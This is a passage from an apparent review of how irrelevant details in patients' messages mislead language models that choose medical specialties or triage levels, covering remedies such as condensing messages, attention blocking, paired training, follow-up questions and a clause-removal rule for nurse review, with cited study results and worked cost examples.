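In the Qwen models, the features kept 45% to 86% of their above-chance accuracy on patients' questions, which is encouraging for work on lay descriptions. But the study did not trace any misdirected referrals. The method also needs access to a model's internal numbers, which hospitals rarely have for commercial models.

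### An order of work for one failed case

1. Save the message, instructions, department list, model version and any reasoning. Run the case 20 times to see how often the error recurs.
2. Ask clinicians which department is correct and which details are irrelevant to that choice.
3. Read the reasoning, and any attention weights, for suspects. Keep the other irrelevant details on the list.
4. Remove each clause in turn, then each pair, and record the probabilities of both the chosen and the correct department. Remove harmless clauses of similar length for comparison.
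5. Replace the strongest suspects with natural alternatives, such as "back" for "chest".
6. Put the same words into new cases with other complaints. If they cause errors there too, the fault extends beyond one message.
7. Examine internal features only if the model is open and the edits have left an important question unanswered.

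## Making a model harder to distract

When a paired test shows that irrelevant details change a model's answers, the easiest remedy is to instruct the model to ignore them. Hong and colleagues found that such an instruction did almost nothing on medical exam questions. Xu and colleagues warned GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B more explicitly that a question might contain anecdotes or family history with no bearing on the answer. The scores for how well the models' reasoning matched their answers changed by at most 0.025. The other remedies take more work, and most can cause new errors.

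### Condensing the message first

A builder can split the task into two requests. The first turns the patient's message into a short clinical summary, and the second chooses the specialty from the summary alone. For the patient with the rash, the summary might be "Itchy rash across the chest." That summary leaves out the father's heart surgery, so the surgery can't affect the choice of specialty.

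In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) introduced a way to make a model harder to distract. They had Llama-2-70B rewrite each question without its irrelevant parts and then answer the rewritten version. In one arithmetic problem about Mary's candy, an added sentence says that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. The model answered 328 with that sentence included and 25, the correct answer, after rewriting the problem without it. On problems with irrelevant sentences on the same topic as the question, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%.

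Hong and colleagues tried this rewriting on MedQA-TD, their set of exam questions with especially damaging distractors. Accuracy rose by 15.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 8.1 for Meerkat and 2.8 for Qwen3-8B, and it hardly changed on questions without distractors. When the rewrite kept the distractor, accuracy rose by at most 0.9 points, so the model still has to recognise what is irrelevant when it rewrites the question. Rewriting also took three to four seconds per question, compared with about 0.04 seconds for a direct answer.

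### Condensed notes in a children's emergency department

In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested condensing on 353 records from a children's emergency department. Nurses, not lay people, wrote the notes, and the models had to give an ESI level rather than a specialty. Nine open models rated each child from the full triage note and from a short vignette summarising it. The table shows results for five of them, with full notes first and vignettes second.

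| Model | Disagreed with the nurse | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.4% → 51.7% | 6.0% → 20.7% | 53.4% → 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.5% → 45.6% | 13.6% → 18.1% | 46.9% → 27.5% |
| MedGemma-4B-IT | 57.7% → 67.6% | 30.4% → 57.6% | 26.7% → 10.1% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 45.6% → 45.5% | 34.2% → 22.2% | 11.4% → 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.7% → 52.6% | 32.4% → 22.2% | 50.2% → 30.4% |

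Disagreement fell in eight of the nine models, though in MedGemma-27B-IT the change was negligible. A developer who looked only at disagreement would use vignettes with Qwen2.5-7B, but this would raise the number of under-triaged children from about 21 to 73. The most worrying errors, in which the nurse chose level 2 and the model chose a less urgent level, rose from 5.4% of records to 11.4%.

Qwen2.5-7B may not have judged the children any better from the vignettes. With the full notes, it rated more than half of them too urgent. If the vignettes simply made every child seem less ill, over-triage would fall and under-triage would rise, but total disagreement would still fall because over-triage was the more common error.

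Aljohani and colleagues attribute the poor results on full notes to noise and irrelevant content, but they did not add or remove particular details. Another of their experiments suggests that irrelevant text does not fully explain the results. When the models received separate fields for the chief complaint, vital signs and examination instead of a note, MedGemma-27B-IT's disagreement rose from 45.6% to 82.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose slightly to 61.4%. They suggest that the fields left out useful cues from the narrative.

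The nurses' ratings are also an imperfect standard. When physicians reviewed the first 100 cases, they agreed with the nurse in 74. The researchers chose unusually complete records, so results might be worse with ordinary notes.

### How a summary loses the decisive symptom

A pediatric emergency physician compared 50 of the vignettes with the original notes and judged 45 faithful. Most of the other five omitted something, and none contained invented findings. Omissions are hard to catch in use because a summary with a missing symptom can still read well.

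The model that writes the summary has to decide what matters before anyone knows which specialty the patient needs. Suppose a patient writes:

> My left arm has been aching. It comes on when I walk uphill and goes away when I sit down. I carried a sofa upstairs last month.

| Summary | Likely referral |
|---|---|
| "Left arm ache. Carried a sofa last month." | Orthopaedics |
| "Left arm ache, brought on by walking uphill and relieved by rest." | Cardiology |

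A model told to keep the complaint and its likely cause could easily write the first summary, because the hill may look like background and the sofa like a cause. The model could not then recover the heart symptom in the second request.

People and models also disagree about which sentences matter. In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) had 36 physician trainees label every sentence in a set of exam-style cases as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant. Keeping only the highly relevant sentences made most models more accurate, although it sometimes lowered Qwen 72B's accuracy. But GPT-4o's labels matched the trainees' only 47.7% of the time, so it would have cut different sentences. The researchers also kept labels only from trainees who had answered the question correctly, which happened in fewer than half of attempts, whereas a summary written at intake isn't screened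 this way.

Reducing the message to a single complaint is riskier still. In *Evaluating robustness of language models for chief complaint extraction from patient-generated text*, Valmianski, Goodwin and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to match patients' reasons for booking a visit, written in 50 characters or fewer, to 795 standard complaints. The best classifier scored 0.39 on a measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect. It relied on word counts, and when the researchers misspelled key words, it tended to guess common complaints such as cough or back pain. Current LLMs should cope better with spelling, but a single label like "arm pain" would still omit relevant details such as the hill.

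A safer summary keeps the timing, triggers and location of each symptom in the patient's own words, and records who has each symptom. Weston and Sukhbaatar also suggest giving the model both the summary and the original so that nothing is lost, but note that the irrelevant text can then still affect the answer. Another option, which no one appears to have tested, is to choose the department from the summary and rate urgency from the full message.

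### Blocking one sentence inside the model

A builder with an open model can leave the message intact and stop the model from drawing on one sentence. Hong and colleagues call their method EXCISE. It first measures the lead of the model's preferred answer over the runner-up, then blocks attention to each sentence in turn and measures the lead again:

**influence of a sentence = lead with every sentence − lead with that sentence blocked**

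The sentence with the most influence could be a distractor or the most important finding in the case. To tell which, the method compares the model's internal representation of that sentence with its representation of the rest of the case. The method blocks the sentence only if it fits the rest of the case much worse than the other sentences do.

On MedQA-TD, this method raised the accuracy of three 8-billion-parameter models by 16.7 to 22.8 points. It lowered their accuracy on questions without distractors by 1.5 to 2.1 points. That drop grew to 7.9 to 10.2 points when the researchers left out the comparison and always blocked the most influential sentence. The comparison worked least well on MedQA-TD's remarks about bystanders, possibly because a relative's illness resembles the rest of a medical case.

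EXCISE needs a list of answer options, which a referral system has. It also needs at least three sentences, and many patients write fewer. Another risk, which the exam questions did not test, is that EXCISE could block the symptom that makes a case an emergency. If a patient describes an itchy rash at length and then mentions trouble breathing, the mention of breathing may strongly influence the answer and fit poorly with the rest of the message, so EXCISE could block it.

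### Training on paired cases

Training can teach a model when to ignore a detail. The builder adds a distractor to a correctly labelled message and keeps the label. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a general version of this method, in which each training example gets variants with up to three irrelevant instructions and three irrelevant pieces of data. The correct output is the same for every variant, so training penalises a model whose answer changes.

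The update rule for the invented rash classifier shows why this works. Training on the plain message about a chest rash raised the dermatology weight of each word by about 0.04. Adding the father's surgery lowers the probability of dermatology from 0.57 to 0.23, so training on the longer message raises each dermatology weight by 0.1 × (1 − 0.23), or about 0.08. The cardiology weights, including the one for the father's surgery, fall by the same amount.

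If the builder adds heart operations only to skin patients' messages, however, the model may learn that a father's heart surgery means dermatology. Each kind of distractor should appear with many specialties. The training set also needs cases in which the same detail matters and cases in which a change of location changes the answer:

| Patient's words | Label | What the example teaches |
|---|---|---|
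| "An itchy rash has spread across my back." | Dermatology | The basic complaint |
| "An itchy rash has spread across my chest. My father had heart surgery." | Dermatology | New location and distractor, same label |
| "My chest feels tight on the stairs. My father had heart surgery." | Cardiology | The same family history where it is relevant |
| "I've found a painless lump in my breast." | Breast surgery | A location that decides the referral |
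| "I've found a painless lump in my testicle." | Urology | The same complaint elsewhere, with a new label |

A transformer can learn to treat a father's surgery as relevant in one message and irrelevant in another, but it needs training examples of both. *CoBA* (2025) notes that misleading correlations in text often form around single words, and cites earlier studies that weakened these correlations by making small edits to training sentences.

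Two medical benchmarks show how to build pairs of similar cases with different correct answers. In an example from *MedEinst* (2026), both cases have the same long list of symptoms and the same distracting family history, but one item in the patient's own history changes from a collapsed lung to a blood clot in a deep vein. *MamaReason* (2026) also uses pairs of related clinical cases and checks whether a model gets both right. Its pairs can differ in several findings, so a failure doesn't always show which change the model missed.

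No published study seems to have trained a referral model on such pairs and then measured its pull rate. The nearest medical evidence comes from *Knowing or Guessing?* (2025), which tested models that answer questions about medical images. These models gave inconsistent answers to questions with the same meaning. Training them for consistency, together with a contrastive method, made them more robust. Outside medicine, *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that an extra training reward called RARE reduced reasoning based on distractors and led to higher accuracy than rewarding correct answers alone.

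Paired training can go wrong in ways that an ordinary test won't show. The model may learn to recognise the style of the program that wrote the distractors, so the test set should include asides from real patients. It may also learn to ignore family history or body parts altogether, so the test set should also include cases where those details matter, such as the lumps.

### Training on a hospital's own cases

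Most medical training uses ordinary labelled cases, not pairs. Aljohani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on vignettes from the same hospital's other records, with the nurses' ESI levels as labels. Disagreement fell from 51.7% to 42.3% with 2,000 vignettes, 35.5% with 10,000 and 25.9% in the best version, trained on roughly 70,000. Under-triage in that version was 13.4%, lower than before training but more than double the untrained model's 6.0% on full notes.

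A small BERT classifier trained for the same task disagreed with the nurses in 29.3% of cases, so most of the benefit came from the hospital's data rather than the larger model. Other additions made the trained Qwen model worse. Disagreement was 33.2% when several copies with different instructions voted, 43.8% or slightly less when they debated first, and 66.2% when the model received passages from the ESI handbook. The handbook helped GPT-4o, whose disagreement fell from 57.0% to 48.2%.

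The researchers also looked at the trained model's attention weights. The model gave more attention to words about breathing, pain and age when its rating was correct, and to "management", "process", "reported", "home" and the names of medicines when it was wrong. They suggest that narrative details may sometimes distract the model, but note that attention weights don't prove causation. This model was trained to work from vignettes, so condensing had apparently left such words in.

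Training on nurses' ratings also teaches a model the nurses' habits. The researchers report that nurses at this hospital routinely give level 3 to more than a quarter of the patients who should have a less urgent level. A model that copied the nurses perfectly would do the same.

Liu and colleagues' results give some idea of how much training data a specialty referral model needs. Their BERT classifier chose the right department in 8.1% of cases after training on 50 examples and in 75.8% after training on 400. Qwen2.5-3B reached 75.8% with 250 examples. These figures don't measure how well the trained models resist distractors.

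### Asking the patient

A message that mentions the chest leaves open whether the patient feels anything there apart from the itch. A triage nurse would ask. Suppose the invented classifier gives the patient with the rash a 0.77 probability of cardiology, and the system asks, "Do you have any pain or tightness in your chest?" If 10% of heart patients and 90% of skin patients would say no, then a "no" changes the probability to

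**P(cardiology | "no") = (0.77 × 0.10) / (0.77 × 0.10 + 0.23 × 0.90) = 0.27**

The system now chooses dermatology. A question that heart and skin patients would answer the same way, such as when the father had his operation, would leave the probability at 0.77. The question's wording matters too, because "How bad is your chest pain?" assumes a symptom that the patient hasn't reported.

Liu and colleagues used 860 medical records to test the effect of letting LLMs question patients. GPT-4o played each patient using the record, and 22 LLMs asked questions and named a department for the patient after each turn. The table shows their accuracy at the start and five turns later.

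| Model | 45 departments | 25 departments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.8% → 73.1% | 71.7% → 81.6% |
| o1 | 64.1% → 70.0% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| GPT-4o | 62.4% → 67.9% | 72.8% → 77.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.2% → 46.4% | 56.2% → 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.3% → 55.1% | 69.3% → 57.5% |
| Mixtral | 45.0% → 21.5% | 65.1% → 30.5% |

These results support Liu and colleagues' view that asking questions is the main advantage of LLMs in referral, but only for the strongest models. With the longer department list, 9 of the 22 models were less accurate after five turns than at the start. GPT-5's accuracy dipped to 64.3% after the first turn, and most of its gain came in the last two, so a service that allowed only one question would have gained no accuracy.

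The researchers also measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many departments:

**H = −Σ P(S) ln P(S)**

GPT-3.5's entropy fell sharply during the conversation, but its accuracy barely improved. In the rash example, the system is wrong before the question about chest pain, with an entropy of 0.54. After the answer "no", it is right, although its entropy has risen to 0.58. Rewarding the system for becoming more certain would therefore penalise this useful question.

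These results don't show that questions correct errors caused by distractors, because the researchers didn't add any distractors. A simulated patient working from a medical record is also likely to be more orderly than a real one. Questions, particularly open ones such as "Is there anything else?", could even introduce distractors. They might prompt a patient to mention a brother's pacemaker, for example. But open questions can also bring out a decisive symptom, so removing them wouldn't clearly help.

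### Gathering facts and using them

A model can ask good questions and still misjudge the answers. Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) tested the two abilities separately in *ELICITED*, using 4,041 emergency department records. In one experiment, 11 models questioned the same simulated patients for up to ten rounds, and the researchers counted how many of the available facts each model obtained. In the other, every model rated the urgency of the same finished conversations. Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement with the recorded ESI level, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

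| Model | Facts obtained | Agreement on urgency | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 68.0% | 0.052 | 62.1% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 67.7% | 0.124 | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 66.1% | 0.400 | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.9% | 0.517 | 41.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 58.1% | 0.404 | 45.3% |

GLM-4.7-Flash obtained the most facts but was the worst of the 11 models at rating urgency. Gemma 4 12B tied for the fewest facts but was among the best at using them. After two rounds, the models had obtained between 18.9% and 19.8% of the facts, and larger differences appeared only in later rounds.

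The answers contained useful evidence. Srirag and colleagues gave a simple statistical classifier the facts that had come up so far in each conversation. By the tenth round it chose the recorded level 59% of the time, compared with 42% for always choosing the most common level. The LLMs they tested barely improved as conversations went on, which supports their view that the LLMs' difficulty was in using the evidence.

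A builder could therefore have one model ask the questions and another make the decision, though Zhu, Shi and Zhou did not test such combinations. They also found that a model's stated confidence was not a reliable warning of errors. Compared with when they were right, most models with enough cases to compare were about equally confident or more confident when they rated a level 1 or 2 patient as level 4 or 5. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in those errors.

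### Stronger models and longer reasoning

Switching to a stronger model is often the easiest change to make, and in exam-style tests the models with higher original scores usually lost less when distractors were added. In a related experiment that bears on the length of the department list, *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical questions with one, two or three wrong options. Adding a second wrong option to exam questions lowered the smallest Qwen 2.5 model's score by 14 points and the largest's by 7. On harder cases from a medical journal, the gap between the two was smaller, with drops of 14 and 10 points. The patient descriptions did not change, so the result concerns competing answers, not irrelevant details.

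The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. Hong and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off and on. Distractors lowered its accuracy from 63.4% to 33.7% with reasoning off, and from 77.5% to 57.0% with it on, so reasoning reduced the loss from 29.7 points to 20.5. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step, its accuracy rose with and without distractors, but the loss hardly changed (20.0 points, compared with 21.1).

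In other tests, reasoning helped little or did harm. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 10.0 to 13.2 points, depending on the questions. In Liu and colleagues' referral test on fixed text, it raised GPT-5's score from 78.8% to 80.2% but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 77.5% to 66.7%. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* reports little or no benefit in emergency triage, and extended reasoning did not help the models that rated urgency during conversations. A small reasoning model came last in the rare-disease referral test.

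*Lost in the Noise* suggests one reason. On general tasks, distractors that resembled the question made models reason longer and answer less accurately, apparently because the models mistook the distractors for useful information. The father's heart surgery could have that effect on a medical model, since there is a lot to say about inherited heart disease.

Tests of newer models rarely isolate the effect of an irrelevant detail. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that misleading cues often steered GPT-5.4 and two open models to a false answer, more often when the cue named the answer than when it offered false evidence for it. In August 2026, Cai, Bi and colleagues gave 50 urology cases to six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4, in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*. Some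 cases contained a relative's mistaken opinion, reassuring wording or facts in an unusual order. The models chose the right level of care in 89.1% of responses and recognised at least 93% of emergencies, but 3.1% of responses contained a dangerous error.

That is encouraging for misleading details in general, but the researchers did not run the same cases without them, so the errors may have had other causes. Every case was in urology, and the models chose between the emergency department, an outpatient visit and staying at home, rather than between specialties. A builder who switches to a newer model still has to measure whether an irrelevant mention of a body part leads it to choose the wrong specialty.

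### Remedies and the checks to run afterwards

| Remedy | Best evidence | Side effect | Check to run afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore irrelevant details | Almost no effect on exam questions (Hong and colleagues) | False reassurance | Paired test with and without the instruction |
| Condensing the message | Gains of 2.8 to 15.0 points on exam questions (Hong and colleagues); mixed results on urgency (Aljohani and colleagues) | Lost symptoms and, in some models, more under-triage | Count under-triage separately, and have clinicians compare summaries with the original messages |
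| Blocking one sentence | Gains of 16.7 to 22.8 points on exam questions (Hong and colleagues) | May block an unexpected but decisive symptom | Cases with an emergency sign unrelated to the main complaint |
| Training on paired cases | More consistent answers about medical images (*Knowing or Guessing?*); nothing on referral | Model may ignore locations or family history that matter | Control cases where the detail should change the answer, and real patients' asides |
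| Training on local cases | Disagreement with nurses fell from 51.7% to 25.9% (Aljohani and colleagues) | Copies local mistakes | Physicians' review of the labels, then a paired test |
| Follow-up questions | GPT-5 gained 7 to 10 points in referral (Liu and colleagues) | Weaker models get worse, and answers may add distractors | Accuracy after every turn, with talkative test patients |
| Separate models for asking and deciding | Indirect: the best questioner was the worst at rating urgency (Zhu, Shi and Zhou) | More parts that can fail | Test of the whole system as well as each part |
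| Stronger model or longer reasoning | Reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's loss from 29.7 to 20.5 points (Hong and colleagues) | Delay, cost and sometimes lower accuracy | Paired test on the exact version and reasoning setting in use |

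## What a wrong referral costs, and when a person should check

Even with the best of these remedies, some irrelevant details will change a referral. The harm depends on how long the patient then waits for the right doctor and how dangerous that wait is.

Suppose the patient with the itchy chest rash sees a cardiologist. The cardiologist may test the heart, find nothing wrong and refer the patient to a dermatologist, which means a second wait. *Specialist wait time reporting using family physicians’ electronic medical record data* gives a median wait of 42 days across 7,141 referrals, with medians of 38 days for cardiology and 34 for dermatology. A patient who waited the median time for each would see the dermatologist after 72 days instead of 34. A quarter of the cardiology patients waited 79 days or more.

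*Assessing Quality of Referrals to a Community-Based Chronic Pain Clinic* reports that a Canadian clinic rejected 62% of referrals, mainly for avoidable reasons, and that more than half of those never came back. A rejected referral isn't always a wrong one, but a patient sent to the wrong specialty can drop out in the same way.

Misdirected patients can also face delays inside a hospital. *Clinician-Reported Consequences and Patient Outcomes in Disputed Emergency Department Admission Referrals*, a 2026 systematic review, covers cases in which hospital teams disagreed about who should admit a patient. Nine studies from five countries describe patients waiting during the dispute or moving between specialties, and the reviewers have moderate confidence in this finding. They have low confidence in the evidence of harm to patients, which consists of events that clinicians recalled or perceived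 in five single-centre studies.

### When people follow the body part

How often patients go to the wrong specialty depends heavily on the disease. Xie and colleagues report that at the women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou, the rate before the booking app offered guidance was only 0.68% of visits, but this amounted to 12,810 wrong registrations in six months. More than 70% of visits there were to the paediatric department, so choosing a department was probably easier than at a general hospital.

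The rate is much higher for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles. It can begin with a weak hand or leg, which can look like a bone or joint problem, or with slurred speech, which can look like a throat problem. Galvin, Ryan and colleagues (2017), in *The path to specialist multidisciplinary care in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, traced the routes to care of 155 Irish patients. GPs first referred only 44 of them to a neurologist. They first referred another 13 to an ear, nose and throat specialist and 12 to an orthopaedic specialist.

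In Japan, where patients can choose their own clinic, the first specialist often matched the location of the symptom. In *Limb-onset amyotrophic lateral sclerosis patients visiting orthopedist show a longer time-to-diagnosis*, Kano, Iwamoto and colleagues (2013) reviewed 202 patients with the disease at a Tokyo hospital. Of the 124 whose disease began in a limb, 44 saw an orthopaedist first and none saw an ear, nose and throat specialist. Of the 78 whose disease began in the muscles of speech and swallowing, 10 saw an orthopaedist first and 12 saw an ear, nose and throat specialist. People therefore make the same kind of error as a model that chooses a specialist by the location of the symptom.

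The limb patients who started with an orthopaedist were diagnosed more than ten months later than those who started with a neurologist. That is a large part of the time they had left, since about 70% of people with ALS die within three years of their first symptom. The wrong first specialist may not explain the whole delay, because 25 of the 44 also had worn joints in the spine, which an orthopaedist could plausibly blame for the weakness.

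Results from other countries are mixed. *Delayed Diagnosis and Diagnostic Pathway of ALS Patients in Portugal*, a study of 580 patients, also links seeing a neurologist first with a faster and more accurate diagnosis. Galvin and colleagues found almost no difference, at 14.7 months for patients who saw a neurologist early and 15.4 months for the others. But their early group included anyone who saw a neurologist within the first three consultations, so some of those patients had first gone elsewhere.

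The Irish patients who saw a neurologist early cost the health service an average of €2,716 before they reached the specialist ALS clinic, compared with €4,777 for the others. Most of the saving came from fewer hospital stays. Surgeons also carried out seven operations for supposed back or wrist problems on patients whose symptoms turned out to come from ALS.

### The rare-disease figures

Song and colleagues argue that starting in the wrong specialty is an important source of delay in diagnosing rare diseases. They cite a 2022 survey of 6,507 patients and relatives in 41 European countries, which found that 73% of patients had at least one misdiagnosis and that diagnosis took 4.7 years on average (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024, *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*). These figures describe care given by people, not errors made by a model.

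These figures also don't isolate wrong referrals. Faye and colleagues counted a misdiagnosis whenever someone had attributed the symptoms to another disease, neglected them, not taken them seriously or thought they were psychological. The average wait is also much longer than the typical one. Half of the patients were diagnosed within about nine months of their first symptoms, while a quarter waited more than five years.

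Misdiagnosed patients took 5.6 years on average to get the right diagnosis, compared with 2.2 years for patients who weren't misdiagnosed. The misdiagnoses probably caused some of this difference, but a longer search also gives doctors more chances to be wrong. Of the misdiagnosed patients, 68% said the error had delayed the right care and 52% said it had led to inappropriate care. Recruitment through patient organisations and social media may have attracted people with bad experiences, so these percentages could be too high for rare diseases in general.

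### Why errors differ in cost

An accuracy score counts every wrong referral equally, although some are far more dangerous than others.

| Patient | Model's answer | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Itchy rash on the chest | Cardiology, routine | Lost weeks and perhaps needless heart tests |
| Left arm aches on walks uphill and stops at rest | Orthopaedics, routine | Scans of the arm while heart disease goes untreated, and possibly a heart attack |
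| Crushing chest pain now | Cardiology, routine | Right specialty, but a wait that could be fatal |
| Itchy rash and sudden trouble breathing | Dermatology, routine | Possibly fatal allergic reaction |

Trauma services allow for this difference by tolerating more over-triage than under-triage. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support for triage* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) gives the services' usual targets as at most 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage. Actual under-triage by ambulance crews and others in the field has ranged from 14% to 34%.

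A referral system can weigh costs in the same way. Suppose a patient reports only an aching left arm, and the probability that the heart is the cause is *p*. A heart patient sent to orthopaedics incurs a cost *M*, for a missed illness, and a patient with a muscle strain sent to cardiology incurs a cost *W*, for a wasted visit. Cardiology is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means when

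**p > W / (W + M)**

If a missed heart problem is 100 times as bad as a wasted visit, the threshold for sending a patient to cardiology is a 1/101 probability of heart disease, or about 1%. At a probability of 10%, the expected harm, measured in wasted visits, is 10 for orthopaedics (0.10 × 100) and 0.9 for cardiology (0.90 × 1). The patient should therefore see a cardiologist, even though a muscle strain is nine times as likely.

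However, a low threshold makes irrelevant details more likely to change the referral. Suppose a model gives the patient with the rash a 0.5% probability of heart disease, and the mention of the father's surgery raises it to 3%. A model that picks the most likely specialty still chooses dermatology, but one with a 1% threshold chooses cardiology. If many patients mention relatives with heart disease, cardiology will fill up with patients who have rashes, and heart patients will wait longer. Most of the models in *Sense and Sensitivity* already recommended more care than physicians thought necessary. A low probability of a dangerous illness is therefore a better reason to ask another question or involve a nurse than to book a specialist immediately.

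### How referral systems have performed

Gaber and colleagues tested three models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generations on specialty, urgency and diagnosis, using the same 2,000 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of US hospital records. In one version, the models received only symptoms and personal details, to simulate a patient at home. In the other, they also received vital signs. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

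| Decision | What counted as correct | Symptoms only | With vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | The exact ESI level | 62.2% | 64.4% |
| Urgency | The exact level, or one level too urgent | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Specialty | At least one of three suggestions | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| Diagnosis | At least one of the suggestions | 82.0% | 82.1% |

Given only symptoms, the model assigned about 17% of patients a triage level that was either not urgent enough or at least two levels too urgent. A version that could look up research abstracts matched the exact level slightly more often but was slightly worse at choosing the specialty.

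The specialty score is generous, because a patient who receives three suggestions still has to choose one. The reference answers are also less independent than they should be, because the hospital records didn't list which specialist each patient needed and the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet infer it from the final diagnosis. Four clinicians reviewed a sample and accepted 97% of these answers on average, though one of them rejected 9%. A model may still agree with its own earlier judgments more often than another model would. Doctors wrote the symptom histories, so the test included few of the asides that patients add.

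*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, in real outpatient clinics. The trial did not test the choice of specialty. PreA asks about a patient's symptoms and writes a report for the specialist, including possible diagnoses and tests. The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in 24 disciplines at two hospitals in western China. Patients used PreA alone, with help from staff, or not at all.

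| Main outcome | Without PreA | PreA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 4.41 minutes | 3.14 minutes |
| Specialists' rating of the report's usefulness, out of 5 | 1.73 | 3.69 |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.99 |

The specialists' ratings are hard to interpret because the report for patients who didn't use PreA contained only their age and sex. Patients also spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot to shorten the consultation by about a minute and a quarter. That can still help a busy clinic, because patients would otherwise have spent the chatbot time in the waiting room.

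Tao and colleagues recruited patients who already had an appointment with one of the specialists, so PreA could not send them to the wrong department, and the trial did not measure wrong referrals. In a commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) adds that it did not measure repeat visits, time to the correct diagnosis or adverse events. The trial is evidence that a chatbot can prepare patients for a consultation, but not that it can safely choose the specialist.

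### A rule for sending cases to a nurse

A nurse could check every referral, but that would remove much of the reason for using software. The deletion test offers a way to choose which cases to check:

1. The model chooses a specialty from the full message. If the message contains a warning sign of an emergency, the patient gets emergency advice at once and the remaining steps don't apply.
2. Software marks the incidental clauses, such as those about relatives, old injuries or what the patient was doing at the time. It also marks phrases that only give a location, such as "across my chest".
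3. The model chooses again with each marked clause removed in turn.
4. If any removal changes the specialty, a nurse reads the original message and decides.

The rule would send the message about the rash to a nurse if removing the father's surgery changed the model's choice.

The software that marks incidental clauses will make mistakes, but they are less dangerous here than when a model shortens a message before choosing a referral. If the software marks a decisive symptom as incidental, the worst result is usually an unnecessary review, because the shortened message never determines the referral. If it misses a distracting detail, a wrong referral may go unchecked. It should therefore mark any clause that might be incidental.

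As an invented example, suppose 10,000 patients use the system and distractors cause it to refer 200 of them to the wrong specialty. The rule flags 1,500 cases as unstable, including 120 of the 200 errors.

| | Pulled to the wrong specialty | Not pulled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nurse reviews** | 120 | 1,380 | 1,500 |
| **No review** | 80 | 8,420 | 8,500 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

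The nurse catches one error for every 12.5 reviews, and 80 errors remain. A random sample of 1,500 cases would have included only about 30 of the errors. At three minutes per review, the work takes 75 hours, or about 38 minutes for each error caught. That may be too long to spend preventing a wasted cardiology visit, but it is well justified if it prevents a missed heart attack. A hospital short of nurses could review only the cases in which one of the competing answers involves a dangerous illness.

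Removing clauses in pairs as well would probably catch some of the remaining 80 errors, at the price of more reviews.

The rule also misses errors unrelated to distractors, such as those caused by gaps in a model's knowledge of rare diseases, and it can't detect a symptom that the patient never mentioned. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who reports a headache but doesn't mention that it reached its worst within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. Her message has no clause to remove, and the danger would emerge only if she were asked how quickly the pain peaked.

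The example also assumes that the nurse corrects every error. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which an LLM gave harmful advice in 7.8% of consultations, and clinicians followed it fully or partly in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Most of that advice concerned medicines or missed diagnoses, so the 59% figure is not an estimate for triage nurses. But if nurses accepted 59% of the wrong referrals in the example, they would catch 49 errors and leave 151. Asking the nurse to choose a specialty before seeing the model's answer should reduce this risk.

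### Evidence for selective review

No one appears to have tested the clause-removal rule in a referral service. The closest evidence comes from *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*. In it, Zhou and Li (2026) tested a different signal for human review, which is disagreement between two models that read the same message. They used 300 messages that patients had sent to an online medical site, with four possible answers: self-care, a routine visit, a review within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care.

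The five pairs of models disagreed on 32.0% to 42.7% of messages. If a person always resolved the disagreements correctly, the average F1 score across the four answers would rise from 0.464 for the better single model to 0.708 for the best pair. The 0.708 is an upper limit, because reviewers also make mistakes, especially on messages that are hard to judge.

When two models agreed, they were often wrong. The pair with the most accurate shared answers was right on only 59.9% of them. Sending that pair's disagreements to a person would have meant checking 108 of the 300 messages and passing the other 192, about 77 of them with the wrong answer.

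When two models agreed on self-care, they were usually right, but when they agreed that a patient needed a review within 24 to 48 hours, they were right only about a quarter of the time. Zhou and Li suggest that a service might eventually accept self-care answers that the models agree on, with regular audits, while people check every urgent or emergency answer.

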